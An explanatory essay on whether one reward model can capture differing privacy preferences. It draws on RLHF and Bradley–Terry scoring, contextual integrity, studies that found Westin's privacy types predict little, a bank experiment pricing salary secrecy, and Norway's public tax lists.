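# Can one reward model represent the privacy preferences of different people and cultures?

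## What a reward model learns and what a privacy preference is

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's responses. Developers fit it to human judgments about which responses are better, then use the scores to train the system or to choose among its outputs. They usually fit one function to the judgments of many people. This suits subjects on which people mostly agree, but people often disagree about privacy. Some people tell anyone who asks things that others keep from close friends, and expectations also differ between workplaces and countries.

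Suppose an AI assistant has access to a user's email, calendar and payslips, and answers routine messages for her. A colleague writes to ask what she earns. The assistant can state the figure (62,000 a year), give a range (say, 55,000 to 70,000), or decline to answer. Some users would be content with any of these replies, while others would be furious about one of them.

### From choices to scores

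Developers shape replies like this mostly in the later stages of training. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its outputs high scores. To produce the preference data, an annotator (a person who judges responses, usually for pay) normally reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks one.

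The Bradley–Terry model connects those picks to scores. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the two scores, and the logistic function σ converts their difference into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Lambert points out that only the difference between scores matters. Adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself.

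Suppose 100 annotators compare the range with the exact figure as replies to the colleague, and 75 of them pick the range. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make these picks most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log P over the picks. With equal scores, that average is 0.69. A gap of 1.1 in favour of the range lowers it to its minimum, 0.56, because σ(1.1) is 0.75, the share of annotators who chose the range. A gap of 3 would predict that 95% choose the range, and the average would rise to 0.80 because the model would give a probability of only 5% to the choice that 25 annotators made.

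Two different populations could produce the same gap of 1.1. In one, each of the 100 annotators would pick the range three times out of four. In the other, 75 always want the range and 25 always want the figure. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual approach implicitly assumes the first case, treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. That assumption is fair when the question is which summary is more accurate, but it may well be wrong for the salary, since the 25 could simply be people who don't mind colleagues knowing.

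Training then pushes the assistant towards high scores, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. Halpern and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where β sets how hard the training pushes. If the assistant began equally likely to give the range or the figure, and we ignore declining, then with β at 1 it ends up giving the range three times as often as the figure, which matches the annotators. With β at 5, the ratio is about 240 to one, so the reply preferred by three-quarters of annotators makes up more than 99% of the assistant's replies. Selecting outputs by score has an even stronger effect, because a developer who samples both replies and keeps the higher-scoring one will get the range every time.

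### The salary question in five parts

It is easier to say what people disagree about with a description of the situation that includes everything important. The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum (2004) offered one in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. Her theory, contextual integrity, holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the context in which it happens. Secrecy has no special status in the theory. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) specifies flows and norms by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Nissenbaum calls these terms the transmission principle; examples are consent, confidence, reciprocity and legal compulsion.

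| Parameter | A colleague asks | The tax authority asks |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant, acting for the user | The assistant, acting for the user |
| Subject | The user, as an employee | The user, as a taxpayer |
| Recipient | A colleague | The tax authority |
| Information type | Salary | Salary |
| Transmission principle | On request, with no promise of confidence | Required by law |

Nissenbaum uses both cases herself, observing that people do not ask coworkers about their salaries but must reveal their earnings to the US tax authority. She sees no sacrifice of privacy in the tax requirement because the flow is appropriate. Smaller changes can matter as much. If the colleague has just disclosed her own pay, the transmission principle becomes reciprocity, and a refusal looks ruder. If the assistant gives a range instead of an exact salary, the information type becomes coarser.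 Nissenbaum has also become more receptive to a sixth parameter, use, which the computer scientist Anupam Datta urged her to adopt. Here it would distinguish a colleague preparing for her own pay negotiation from one who is merely curious.

She insists on specifying all five because a description that omits any of them is ambiguous. Her survey experiments with Kirsten Martin support the claim that people interpret such descriptions differently. This is a problem when collecting data for a reward model. Annotators who read only that "someone" wants to know what the user earns will imagine different people, and part of their disagreement will come from the wording. Naming the colleague in the prompt would reduce that part, but other disagreement would remain no matter how complete the description.

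### Norms and preferences

A privacy norm is a shared expectation in a group about which flows of information are acceptable. A privacy preference is what one individual accepts in a given situation. A person may accept a flow that the norm rules out, or object to one that it allows. In an office where nobody discusses pay, an assistant's user may want her colleagues to know her salary because she thinks silence helps only the employer. An assistant that follows the office norm then acts against her wishes about her own information. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, borrow an example of the second case from Nissenbaum, in which US physicians have to report certain diseases to the authorities. A patient may resent this, but the practice serves public health and her objection does not overturn it.

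A preference also carries less weight when the information is about someone else. If the colleague asks what the user's manager earns, the user may not mind the assistant answering, but that doesn't settle whether it should.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that researchers repeatedly confuse norms with preferences. They reviewed nine projects that apply contextual integrity to language models and concluded that all nine had substituted something else for norms, usually laws or the opinions of survey participants. One of these projects, by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, had eight annotators rate information flows, with the stated aim of capturing expectations across the population. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept surveys as a starting point but object to treating the results as the norm itself, because in Nissenbaum's theory a norm must also be judged by whose interests it serves and whether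 it supports the purposes of its context.

The same complaint applies to reward models. A reward model learns to predict annotators' picks. Those picks express either the annotators' own preferences or their guesses about a norm, depending on the question the developers asked. Either way, they don't include the preference of a user who was not among the annotators. *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that norms capture what a group expects but miss how individuals behave. It defines privacy preferences as situated judgments about whether and how to disclose something. The "how" matters because people often adjust the amount of detail they give, as with the salary range, instead of disclosing everything or nothing.

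### Three meanings of "one reward model"

The question of whether one reward model can represent different people's privacy preferences has three versions, which differ in what the model receives as input.

A pooled reward, r(x, y), depends only on the prompt x and the response y, not on the user. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an influential example. The company hired about 40 contractors to write and compare responses, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The paper acknowledges that no system can align with everyone's preferences at once, and suggests models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups.

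That suggestion leads to a group-conditioned reward, r(x, y, g), where g is the user's country, culture or segment. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds one that scores an answer given the culture, the scenario and the question. Two people from the same culture still get the same score for the same answer, so the reward is still pooled within each group.

A user-conditioned reward, r(x, y, u), also takes information about the individual, such as her past choices or rules she has written. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a compact way to build one. All users share a set of reward directions, and each user has her own weights on them. For example, two directions might be informativeness and discretion, though directions learned from data may not have such clear names. Stating the figure scores 2 on informativeness and 0 on discretion,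 declining scores 0 and 2, and giving the range scores 1.2 on both. For a user with weights of 1 and 0.2, stating the figure has the highest reward at 2.0, followed by the range at 1.44 and declining at 0.4. If the weights are swapped, declining has the highest reward. This is one reward model in the engineering sense, with one set of shared parameters, but it doesn't apply a single standard to everyone.

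Even a pooled reward can handle a great deal of variation if the variation appears in the prompt. It can score the exact figure low when a colleague asks and high when the tax authority does, because the recipient is part of x. It can respond to the purpose of the request in the same way. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset of more than 20,000 paired examples in which the preferred response flips when the context changes. It also cautions that existing models sometimes neglect the context that a prompt supplies. Better training can reduce this weakness, and the form of the function does not prevent it from doing so.

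People can also want different things in the same situation, and a function of x and y alone can't represent that. Suppose Ana and Bo each have an assistant, and the same colleague sends both assistants the same question on the same terms. Ana's preference requires r(x, figure) to be higher than r(x, decline), and Bo's requires it to be lower. No single r(x, y) can do both, and collecting more comparisons won't help. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the same example with writing style: one user prefers a formal reply, another prefers a casual one, and the shared reward ends up rating the replies about equally, which satisfies neither user.

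*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgment but isn't given to the reward model. The annotator's identity is a typical example, since developers combine everyone's choices anonymously. The paper proves that when annotators disagree, the fitting procedure resolves the conflict by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by how often it beats the others.

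Hidden context can be supplied in the prompt. If the prompt includes a note that Ana is happy to discuss pay with colleagues, a function with the same architecture becomes a user-conditioned reward, but the note has to be right. Pitis and colleagues give an upper bound on the error in a predicted score difference. It is the sum of two parts: the error the model would make if it knew the true context, and the change in its prediction that comes from guessing the context wrongly. In the salary example, a model may know how a reserved person would want the colleague answered but misjudge whether this user is reserved, or the reverse.

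### Two errors with different costs

An assistant that misjudges its user can err by over-disclosure, sharing what she wanted kept private, or by over-withholding, keeping back what she wanted shared. Both errors need to be measured, because an assistant that shared nothing would get a perfect score if only leaks were counted. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), annotators mark whether each response leaks sensitive information and whether it omits information that the task needs.

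One of the two errors can be much more harmful than the other. The user can tell her colleague the figure tomorrow, but she cannot make the colleague forget it. In other situations withholding is worse, such as when a paramedic asks about her allergies. Suppose the assistant estimates a probability p that she wants the figure shared, and that wrongly sharing it is C times as harmful as wrongly withholding it. Sharing then has the lower expected harm only when p is above C/(1 + C). This threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally harmful and 0.9 if wrongly sharing is nine times as harmful. In the second case, an assistant that is 75% sure she would want to share the figure should still withhold it.

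The Bradley–Terry fit does not supply C. The standard loss uses only which answer each annotator picked, so an annotator who slightly prefers the range counts as much as one who would lose a job over the exact figure. Lambert reports that the team behind Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, added a margin to the loss to reflect the strength of each preference, and that the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing improvements. Even an accurate measure of strength would describe the annotator's preference, not the user's. Ana might shrug at a leak that would ruin Bo's position in a pay negotiation, so two users who both prefer the range can still need different thresholds.

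## Westin's three privacy types and the tests they failed

The easiest way to adapt a reward model to different users is to sort them into a few types. A developer can do this with a short questionnaire, then fit a group-conditioned reward without learning about each person separately. A famous set of privacy types comes from Alan Westin (1929–2013), a professor of public law and government at Columbia University, who divided the US public into privacy fundamentalists, privacy pragmatists and the privacy unconcerned. His division influenced American research, business and policy for decades, but researchers who tested it found that it hardly predicts what people will share.

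### Three statements and a remainder

Westin's types came out of commercial polling. Inverardi, Migliarini and Palmiero (2023), in *Systematic Review on Privacy Categorization*, report that he consulted on more than 100 consumer surveys. The work grew out of his consulting for information-intensive companies, and few scholars examined it in depth because he didn't publish it in academic journals. His first index, in 1990, used four questions, including one about whether the federal government had been invading citizens' privacy since Watergate. Three or four privacy-concerned answers meant high concern, two meant moderate, and one or none meant low. Over the next few years he adapted the index to the subject of each survey, producing a Medical Privacy Concern Index, a Computer Fear Index and a Distrust Index.

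The best-known version is the Privacy Segmentation Index of 1995. Woodruff, Pihur and colleagues (2014), in *Would a privacy fundamentalist sell their DNA for $1000*, set out how it works. Respondents say on a four-point scale how strongly they agree with three statements, which run roughly as follows:

1. Consumers have lost all control over how companies collect and use their personal information.
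2. Most businesses treat the personal information they hold properly and confidentially.
3. Today's laws and organisational practices protect consumer privacy reasonably well.

The privacy-concerned answers are to agree with the statement about control and to disagree with the ones about businesses and laws. People who give all three are fundamentalists, people who give none are unconcerned, and everyone else is a pragmatist.

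Inverardi and colleagues reproduce Westin's 2002 descriptions of the three types. Fundamentalists think more people should refuse to hand over information, and want strong privacy laws. The unconcerned don't understand why people worry about privacy. Pragmatists look at what an organisation wants to know and why, consider the risks, and check whether it follows fair practices before deciding.

The shares have varied considerably between surveys. In the table, Mechanical Turk is Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and Google Consumer Surveys showed short questionnaires to people who wanted to read paid web content. The last row shows the shares that would result if everyone answered at random.

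| Survey | Fundamentalists | Pragmatists | Unconcerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westin's 2002 description | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| Harris–Westin, 2001 | 34% | 58% | 8% |
| Harris–Westin, 2003 | 26% | 64% | 10% |
| Google Consumer Surveys, January 2014 | 38% | 57% | 6% |
| Mechanical Turk, 2014 | 49% | 40% | 10% |
| Coin flips | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |

The coin-flip row follows from the scoring rule. If we reduce each answer to concerned or not concerned, there are eight possible patterns, of which one makes a fundamentalist, one makes an unconcerned person, and six make a pragmatist. Random answers would therefore make someone a pragmatist 75% of the time (under the 1990 rule, they would put someone in the middle group only 37.5% of the time). Fundamentalists are at least twice as common among real respondents as chance would make them, so people who distrust companies evidently tend to distrust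 the laws as well. The index does measure something, probably a general distrust of the institutions that hold personal data. But a survey that classifies 64% of people as pragmatists is not evidence that 64% of people weigh the pros and cons.

None of the three statements mentions weighing anything. A woman who thinks consumers have lost control but trusts both businesses and the law counts as a pragmatist. So does a man who thinks consumers still have control but trusts neither businesses nor the law, although he disagrees with her about every statement.

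The rule also ignores how strongly people feel. Woodruff and colleagues had run a pilot in April 2013, shortly before Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, so they could compare answers from before and after. Concern about control and about the laws rose by about 0.08 points on the four-point scale. The shares of the three types did not change significantly, because most people who changed their answers moved from "somewhat" to "strongly" on the same side.

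This criticism matters outside polling because the pragmatist type has also been used in policy arguments. Inverardi and colleagues describe Westin's segmentation as a foundation of "notice and choice", the dominant US approach to privacy regulation, in which companies disclose what they do with data and consumers pick the services that suit them. That approach makes sense if most consumers are pragmatists in Westin's sense. *Privacy Fundamentalists Don’t Care About the Privacy Preferences of the Silent Majority* (2020), a commentary from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, still describes most people as pragmatists who make trade-offs such as signing up for a grocery store's loyalty card.

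### Asking people what they would share

Woodruff and colleagues tested the types directly. In early 2014 they had 1,000 US workers on Mechanical Turk fill in Westin's index, other privacy scales and nine personality measures. They recruited the workers with an advertisement that did not mention privacy. After a week, 884 of them completed a second survey, in which each person imagined being in three situations drawn at random from a set of 20. In one, a marketing company offers $1,000 and free genetic testing in return for the rights to all the person's present and future medical records. Another involves a shop's loyalty card, and another an app through which friends share their locations publicly. Participants rated how likely they would be to go along with each situation, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

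The three types did not differ significantly in any of the 20 situations. Four differences looked marginal but disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A person's type accounted for an average of 2% of the variance in the answers to a situation, and at most 7%. Even 2% is an overestimate, because about 128 people answered each question, and three labels assigned to 128 people at random would account for about 1.6% of the variance. About half of the answers at each end of the willingness scale came from fundamentalists.

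The researchers also tested whether a general attitude predicts how people feel about consequences better than it predicts their reaction to a request. They showed each participant three possible outcomes per situation and asked again, this time telling them to assume that the outcome shown was the only one. With the medical records, for example, the data might help cure a deadly disease that nobody in the family has, or the person might lose a job because genetic information wrongly suggests a future illness. Across 74 such outcomes, there were again no significant differences between the types.

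The researchers also sorted the situations by how much they had to do with consumer privacy, the subject of Westin's index, and the types did no better in the consumer ones. Only about 13 unconcerned people answered each question, so a moderate difference could go unnoticed. But when the researchers pooled the answers to all 20 situations in one model, the general privacy scales, including Westin's, still had only small effects that did not look robust. The evidence is still limited because the choices were hypothetical and most participants were Americans under 35 who do online tasks for money. Woodruff and colleagues say that failing to find a correlation doesn't prove there is none.

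Their result fits earlier ones. They cite Malheiros and colleagues, who found that the types failed to predict which personal details people disclosed online. They also cite a 2005 study by Consolvo and colleagues, who found the types a poor guide to how people would answer requests for their location from people they knew. Those requests resemble the colleague's question about salary more than anything involving a marketing company does.

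Participants' views of the particular situation did predict their willingness. Each step up in perceived risk lowered the answer by about a third of a point. People were also more willing if they saw an advantage for themselves, if they thought the situation was likely to happen to them and, to a small extent, if they felt they could foresee the consequences. Some of this is close to circular, since a person who would refuse an offer is likely to call it risky too. Still, *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) also emphasizes risk. Based on an online field experiment, it attributes the "privacy paradox", the apparent mismatch between people's stated concern for privacy and their readiness to disclose, to structural uncertainty about risk rather than to inconsistency in people. If that is right, a general attitude will be a poor guide to people's choices wherever they can't tell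 what harm a disclosure might do them.

### The same person, a different company

Woodruff and colleagues also ran an experiment with 6,000 people on Google Consumer Surveys. A thousand rated Westin's original statements, and the others rated versions that named a specific company instead of companies or businesses in general. With the original wording, 37% were classified as fundamentalists and 5% as unconcerned. When the statements named Amazon, 18% were fundamentalists and 25% were unconcerned. When they named Walmart, 34% were fundamentalists and 16% were unconcerned.

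Changing the recipient alone halved the number of fundamentalists. Westin's wording is ambiguous in the way Nissenbaum warned about, and a respondent's type depends partly on which company they think of.

In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) gave 569 people short vignettes describing information flows, systematically varying who received the data and what the recipient did with it. Respondents rated how well each vignette met their privacy expectations, and the researchers also classified the respondents by Westin's method. Westin type had little effect on the ratings compared with the recipient and the use. Even the unconcerned rated the vignettes, on average, as falling short of their expectations, and people of all three types largely agreed about what counts as a violation. Martin ran a larger survey of the same kind about mobile phones, in which 1,915 respondents rated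 about 40 vignettes each, and again found support for contextual integrity.

Martin and Nissenbaum conclude that focusing on differences between consumers obscures how much they agree. This is an argument for a pooled reward model. If people react mostly to who receives the information and how it is used, and react alike, then a model given a full description of the situation needs little information about the user.

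The evidence supports that conclusion only for part of the problem. The respondents rated whether a flow of information met their expectations, and such ratings are closer to norms than to preferences. People can agree that a company shouldn't sell their data and still disagree about whether to tell a colleague what they earn. The size of the context effect also depends on the vignettes. If they range from harmless to outrageous, context will look dominant whatever the respondents are like.

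### What pragmatists know

Westin's model assumes that pragmatists know what they are trading. In *Alan Westin's Privacy Homo Economicus*, the legal scholars Hoofnagle and Urban tested this with four years of nationwide telephone surveys of internet and mobile phone users. They found that consumers misunderstood business practices and legal protections. When they told pragmatists what a service offered and what information it took in return, the pragmatists did not choose as Westin's model predicts. Hoofnagle and Urban conclude that the typical pragmatist has large gaps in her understanding and that calling her pragmatic is a mistake.

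According to an attendee's notes on a 2014 workshop (Sidstamm, 2014, *Notes July 2014 SOUPS*), the two scholars reported that fundamentalists were significantly better informed about privacy risks than the others, and that all three groups rejected business models that depend on collecting a lot of information. They proposed replacing the three types with two, the resilient (the old fundamentalists) and the vulnerable (everyone else). An earlier study of Californians likewise found that fundamentalists were much more likely to be right about privacy rules (abstract in flyingpenguin, *Privacy Research Challenges Self-Regulation*).

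A reward model fitted to pragmatists' choices could learn their misconceptions along with their preferences. For example, an annotator might approve of an assistant passing a user's sleep records to a fitness app because she assumes the app keeps them to itself. Her choice would enter the training data as evidence that she is relaxed about health information, although she might reverse it if she learned that the app sells the records. The problem is smaller for the salary question, where the user knows her colleague and can guess what will happen if the figure spreads.

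### Attempts at better types

Woodruff and colleagues tested whether Westin had asked reasonable questions but drawn the boundaries between his types in the wrong places. They had a clustering algorithm form three groups from the same answers, which moved almost a third of the fundamentalists into the middle group. The new groups were barely an improvement, differing significantly in one of the 20 situations and on one of the 74 outcomes.

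Dupree and colleagues instead grouped people by knowledge and motivation, using interviews and a survey. They kept the fundamentalists and the "marginally concerned" at the two ends and split the middle into lazy experts, technicians and amateurs. The lazy expert is a useful addition because Westin's index has no category for someone who understands the risks but makes little effort to protect their privacy. In *On the Challenges of Developing a Concise Questionnaire to Identify Privacy Personas* (2022), Biselli, Steinbrink and colleagues point out that Dupree and colleagues gave no figures for the reliability or validity of their survey items. They also note that a later study adopted these personas and found that understanding user groups better could help some people manage their privacy settings.

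Biselli and colleagues then tried to build a short questionnaire that met the usual standards. They started with 81 items on privacy knowledge and behaviour, tested them on German participants, and cut them to 11. Clustering the answers of 656 people produced three groups, which scored high, average and low on both scales. The researchers named them fundamentalists, pragmatists and unconcerned. But reliability and validity fell well below accepted thresholds, and the researchers advise against using the questionnaire in its current form. The clusters are also weak evidence for three distinct types, because an algorithm set to find three groups will find three, and cutting a continuous scale into pieces would be expected to give high, average and low groups.

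Interviews give more detail but cover fewer people. Elueze and Quan-Haase (2018), in *Privacy attitudes and concerns in the digital lives of older adults*, analysed interviews with 40 people aged 65 to 91 in East York, Toronto. Only 13% were fundamentalists, which is evidence against the idea that older people are uniformly guarded. Another 25% were marginally concerned, mostly because they saw their time online as limited and harmless. The pragmatists fell into two groups, an intense one (15%) that disliked giving out information but accepted some trade-offs, and a relaxed one (42%). Two people fitted none of these groups, so they added a fifth type, the cynical experts, who regard breaches as inevitable.

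The number of types varies between studies. Elueze and Quan-Haase describe work by Martin, Gupta and colleagues that found two kinds of pragmatist and no unconcerned people. If the types were natural kinds, one would expect researchers to keep finding the same ones. Studies also disagree about whether type is linked to age. Jennifer King's 2014 study, as Elueze and Quan-Haase summarise it, found that fundamentalists were older and the unconcerned younger, but Woodruff and colleagues found no association between type and age or any other demographic variable.

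Grouping people by what they do is more promising than grouping them by general attitudes. At the 2014 workshop, according to Sidstamm's notes, Bart Knijnenburg argued that disclosure has several dimensions, so a person may be open with one sort of information and closed with another, and he proposed profiles based on behaviour. Pamela Wisniewski sorted Facebook users into six classes by how they used the site's privacy features, and the largest class, the "privacy balancers", looked much like Westin's pragmatists. Sören Preibusch required that any typology assign people to types reliably and that the types predict their preferences. He tried clustering and factor analysis on survey data, but nothing he produced met both requirements.

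Elueze and Quan-Haase still consider Westin's types a useful starting point, and the types may well be useful for describing a population or planning privacy training. Woodruff and colleagues grant that the index is easy to administer and may capture a deep-seated attitude that shows up in neither intentions nor reactions to consequences. But they doubt how well it predicts, and suggest that any segmentation may be limited in this way because it groups people whose decisions depend on details of the situation. Knijnenburg proposes a system that predicts what the user will want and offers tailored support where the prediction is uncertain, which leaves room for a coarse profile at the start.

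### What a segment label would do for a reward model

Of the 100 annotators who compared the two replies to the colleague, 75 preferred the salary range and 25 the exact figure. Suppose a developer splits them into two equal segments, using a label that accounts for 2% of the variance in their preferences, the average that Woodruff and colleagues found. About 81% of one segment and 69% of the other would then prefer the range. A group-conditioned reward can represent this difference by learning a score gap in favour of the range of about 1.5 for one segment and 0.8 for the other, instead of a single gap of 1.1.

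The range scores higher in both groups, so an assistant that picks the higher-scoring reply still gives it to everyone. A label that accounted for 7% of the disagreement between people, the best result in the study, would not help either, since about 86% of one group and 64% of the other would prefer the range. Such labels change the choice only when opinion is closely divided. If the 100 people had split evenly, a label that accounted for 2% would let the assistant satisfy 57 of them instead of 50. Any other label, including country, helps only if it accounts for enough of the disagreement to reverse the ranking of the replies in one group.

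Some of the remaining 98% is noise that no model could capture, such as a participant's passing mood or a careless click. But a better model could capture stable differences between people with the same label and the different ways individuals vary across topics. Suppose Ana tells colleagues what she earns but keeps her health private, while Bo does the reverse. Westin's index may well classify both as pragmatists, and a reward model that receives only that label has to treat them alike on both topics. Adding a type for every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten topics with two options each allow 1,024 patterns. Learning about each individual is easier, and CIDER measures individual variation directly.

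A label can also do harm if a developer relies on its description instead of fitting it to data. A reward model trained on real choices would give "fundamentalist" little weight, because the label predicts little about what a user will share. A language model given the same label in its prompt has no such data about the user, and may follow Westin's description and withhold whatever it can. In the survey by Woodruff and colleagues, about half of the people who said they were extremely likely to disclose were fundamentalists.

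## Salaries, tax records and other money matters: how disclosure norms differ

Country is another label that a developer could give a group-conditioned reward, but the evidence on money suggests that it is less useful than it first appears. Norway lets people look up one another's taxable income on a government website, while in many other countries people avoid telling even close colleagues what they earn. This contrast makes country look more useful than Westin's types, and a reward model given the user's country might answer the colleague's question about salary correctly most of the time. However, laws on financial disclosure, which differ a great deal between countries, are a poor guide to what people find polite, and employees of a single bank can want opposite things.

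### Putting a price on a secret salary

In *The Salary Taboo*, Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2018) describe a field experiment at a large commercial bank in Southeast Asia that chose to stay anonymous. The bank doesn't publish salaries and normally discourages employees from sharing them. The researchers invited 1,899 employees to take a survey, and 755 finished it. Their average age was 29, and 73% were women.

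People often say they value privacy highly and then give it up for very little. Cullen and Perez-Truglia mention an earlier experiment in which the offer of free pizza made students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 54% less likely to protect their friends' contact details. So they used real money to measure how much employees cared whether coworkers learned their salary. They described an email they could send to five named coworkers with the same job title in the same unit, giving the employee's full name and salary and explaining that it was part of an experiment. Each employee chose whether the researchers should send it, then bid up to $125 (about four days' pay) to get that choice.

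A computer then drew a random price. If the price was higher than the bid, the employee received that sum and gave up the choice. If it was lower, the employee got the choice and no money. Suppose an employee values keeping her salary private at $40 and bids $40. At a price of $60, the email goes out and she receives $60, which she prefers to her privacy. At a price of $25, her salary stays private. If she had bid $70, a price of $60 would have left her with privacy she values at $40 when she could have had $60. If she had bid $20, a price of $30 would have given her only $30 for privacy she values at $40. Her best bid is therefore her true valuation. Nobody had to pay out of pocket, and the researchers carried out the bids of only 1% of the people they had invited, partly because the bank didn't want many of these emails sent. Employees didn't know in advance whether their bid would count.

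About half of the 755 answered this version. The others answered the same questions about seniority instead, the number of years since they joined the bank. Seniority is also useful to know when negotiating a raise or a promotion, but it is less sensitive, so comparing the two groups gives some idea of how much of the reluctance is specific to pay.

| | Salary | Seniority |
|---|---|---|
| Would not reveal their own for $125 | 40% | 23% |
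| Find it unacceptable to ask a coworker | 69% | 7% |
| Would feel uncomfortable asking | 89% | 23% |
| Expect the coworker to ask them the same in return | 89% | 93% |

About 80% of employees wanted to keep their salary from the five coworkers, and about 20% wanted the email sent. The strength of these preferences varied widely. Roughly 40% hardly cared, and bid less than $5 for or against disclosure. Another 40% would not reveal their salary even for $125. Among the remaining fifth, some would reveal it for between $5 and $125, and others would give up a substantial sum to have their coworkers told.

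Employees could have told coworkers their salaries themselves, but some gave up money to have the information emailed instead. Cullen and Perez-Truglia suggest that the experiment gave them an excuse to share their salaries without appearing to gloat or drawing coworkers into revealing their own.

An average would describe hardly any of these people. A reward model fitted to their choices but not their bids would lead an assistant to keep salaries from coworkers. That would suit the people who care most about secrecy and matter little to the indifferent ones, but it would be wrong every time for those who really wanted to share.

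Bidding against a computer confuses people, even after practice questions, and the researchers warn that part of the spread may be measurement error. People might also be more willing to mention their pay in conversation, especially if a colleague has just asked, than in an unprompted email. On the other hand, the bank had approved the exercise, so the results leave out any reluctance caused by an employer's disapproval.

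At this bank, employees who thought they were well paid relative to their peers were more inclined to conceal their salaries, contrary to theories of social status, which predict that well-paid people will want others to know. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived relative pay went with a bid about $30 higher for privacy. Cullen and Perez-Truglia think these employees may fear resentment or a weaker position in the next pay negotiation. Since the standard deviation of the bids was $76, perceived relative pay would account for roughly 15% of their variance, compared with an average of 2% for Westin's types in the study by Woodruff and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the two studies measured different things, but it suggests that someone's position in the office can predict privacy preferences better than a general attitude does. Men and women were equally willing to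 reveal their pay.

A user's payslips would show an assistant what she earns, but not what her peers earn or what she believes they earn. The assistant would have to learn that in another way, such as by asking her.

### The reluctance to ask

Employees also disliked asking about salaries. Almost seven in ten considered it unacceptable to ask a coworker about theirs, and nearly nine in ten expected the coworker to ask the same question in return. They expected a return question just as often when asking about seniority, which few people minded, so reciprocity can't explain the reluctance by itself. It matters for salaries because the person asking would then have to reveal their own.

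The researchers measured this reluctance with a guessing game, so that no one had to admit to prying. Employees had three minutes to guess the average salary of five coworkers, and won between $13 and $65 if they came within 5% of the truth. They then estimated how much better they would do with another week to ask around. On average, they expected the extra week to remove 54% of their uncertainty about salaries and 75% of their uncertainty about seniority. A quarter of employees were unwilling to look for salary information even for the top prize.

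Employees' guesses about their coworkers' average salary were poor. They were off by 14.6%, hardly better than the 16% error employees would have made by naming their own salary. Their guesses about seniority were off by 29%, compared with 72% if they had named their own. Employees who had worked with the five coworkers for longer guessed seniority more accurately, but not pay. People at the bank apparently learn how long their colleagues have worked there, but almost nothing about what they earn.

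Yet half of the employees reported discussing salaries with coworkers. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence unless people talk only to a few colleagues they trust. Brandon Smit and Tamara Montag-Smit, writing about their own survey on the LSE Business Review blog, think it is probably very common to exchange pay information with some coworkers and not others. The researchers chose the five recipients in the experiment, so an employee who refused $125 may still have a friend at work who knows exactly what she earns. For the assistant, "a colleague" may then be too coarse a description of the recipient, and who the colleague is might matter more than anything else in the prompt.

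### Norway's tax lists

Tax information has long been public in Norway. According to *Skatteetaten har publisert skattelistene for 2025* (2026), a wire report in the local newspaper Vest-Telemark Blad, officials were already posting lists of each person's tax bill around 1660. In 2001 news organisations put searchable lists online, which let people look someone up from home in a few seconds, although the law had not become more permissive.

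In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, Perez-Truglia (2020) used Norwegian surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that the change widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. The wider gaps could mean that richer people felt better, that poorer people felt worse, or both.

At the bank, the people who believed they were well paid had the most to lose from disclosure, whereas in Norway disclosure favoured the rich, at least relative to the poor. These findings are compatible because the audiences differ. The bank's employees were thinking of five people with the same job, who could resent a difference in pay or use it in a negotiation. A Norwegian's income was visible to neighbours, old classmates and in-laws, most of whom had no stake in it beyond comparing it with their own. So whether a higher income makes a person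 want more or less privacy may depend on who would see the information.

Norwegians also disagreed about the lists, both among politicians and among the public, Perez-Truglia reports in a post on the same LSE blog. Supporters argued that open records deter tax evaders and corrupt politicians, while opponents said that people would use them to snoop on their friends. Some critics compared the system to "having your pay slip hung up in the company canteen," according to NewsInEnglish.no's *New restrictions limit tax snooping*.

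The authorities then let people see who had looked them up. (Vest-Telemark Blad dates this change to 2013, and the American Economic Association, in an article about Perez-Truglia's study, to 2014.) The lists remained open to the public, but searches fell sharply. By nine in the morning on the first release day under the new restrictions, the tax authority had counted 80,177 searches, compared with 726,661 at the same time a year earlier. NewsInEnglish.no reports that searches over the full year fell by 89%, from 17 million to just over 2 million. An official at the tax agency said many people now hesitated to search out of pure curiosity because they couldn't do it anonymously.

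This case separates law from manners unusually clearly, because the searches were legal both before and after the change, yet most of them stopped once the other person could find out. Some of the fall may have come from the inconvenience of logging in, which Vest-Telemark Blad reports became a requirement at the same time, but that alone seems unlikely to have stopped nine searches in ten. In terms of contextual integrity, only the transmission principle changed, because the person being looked up could now see who had searched. The sender, subject, recipient and information type all stayed the same.

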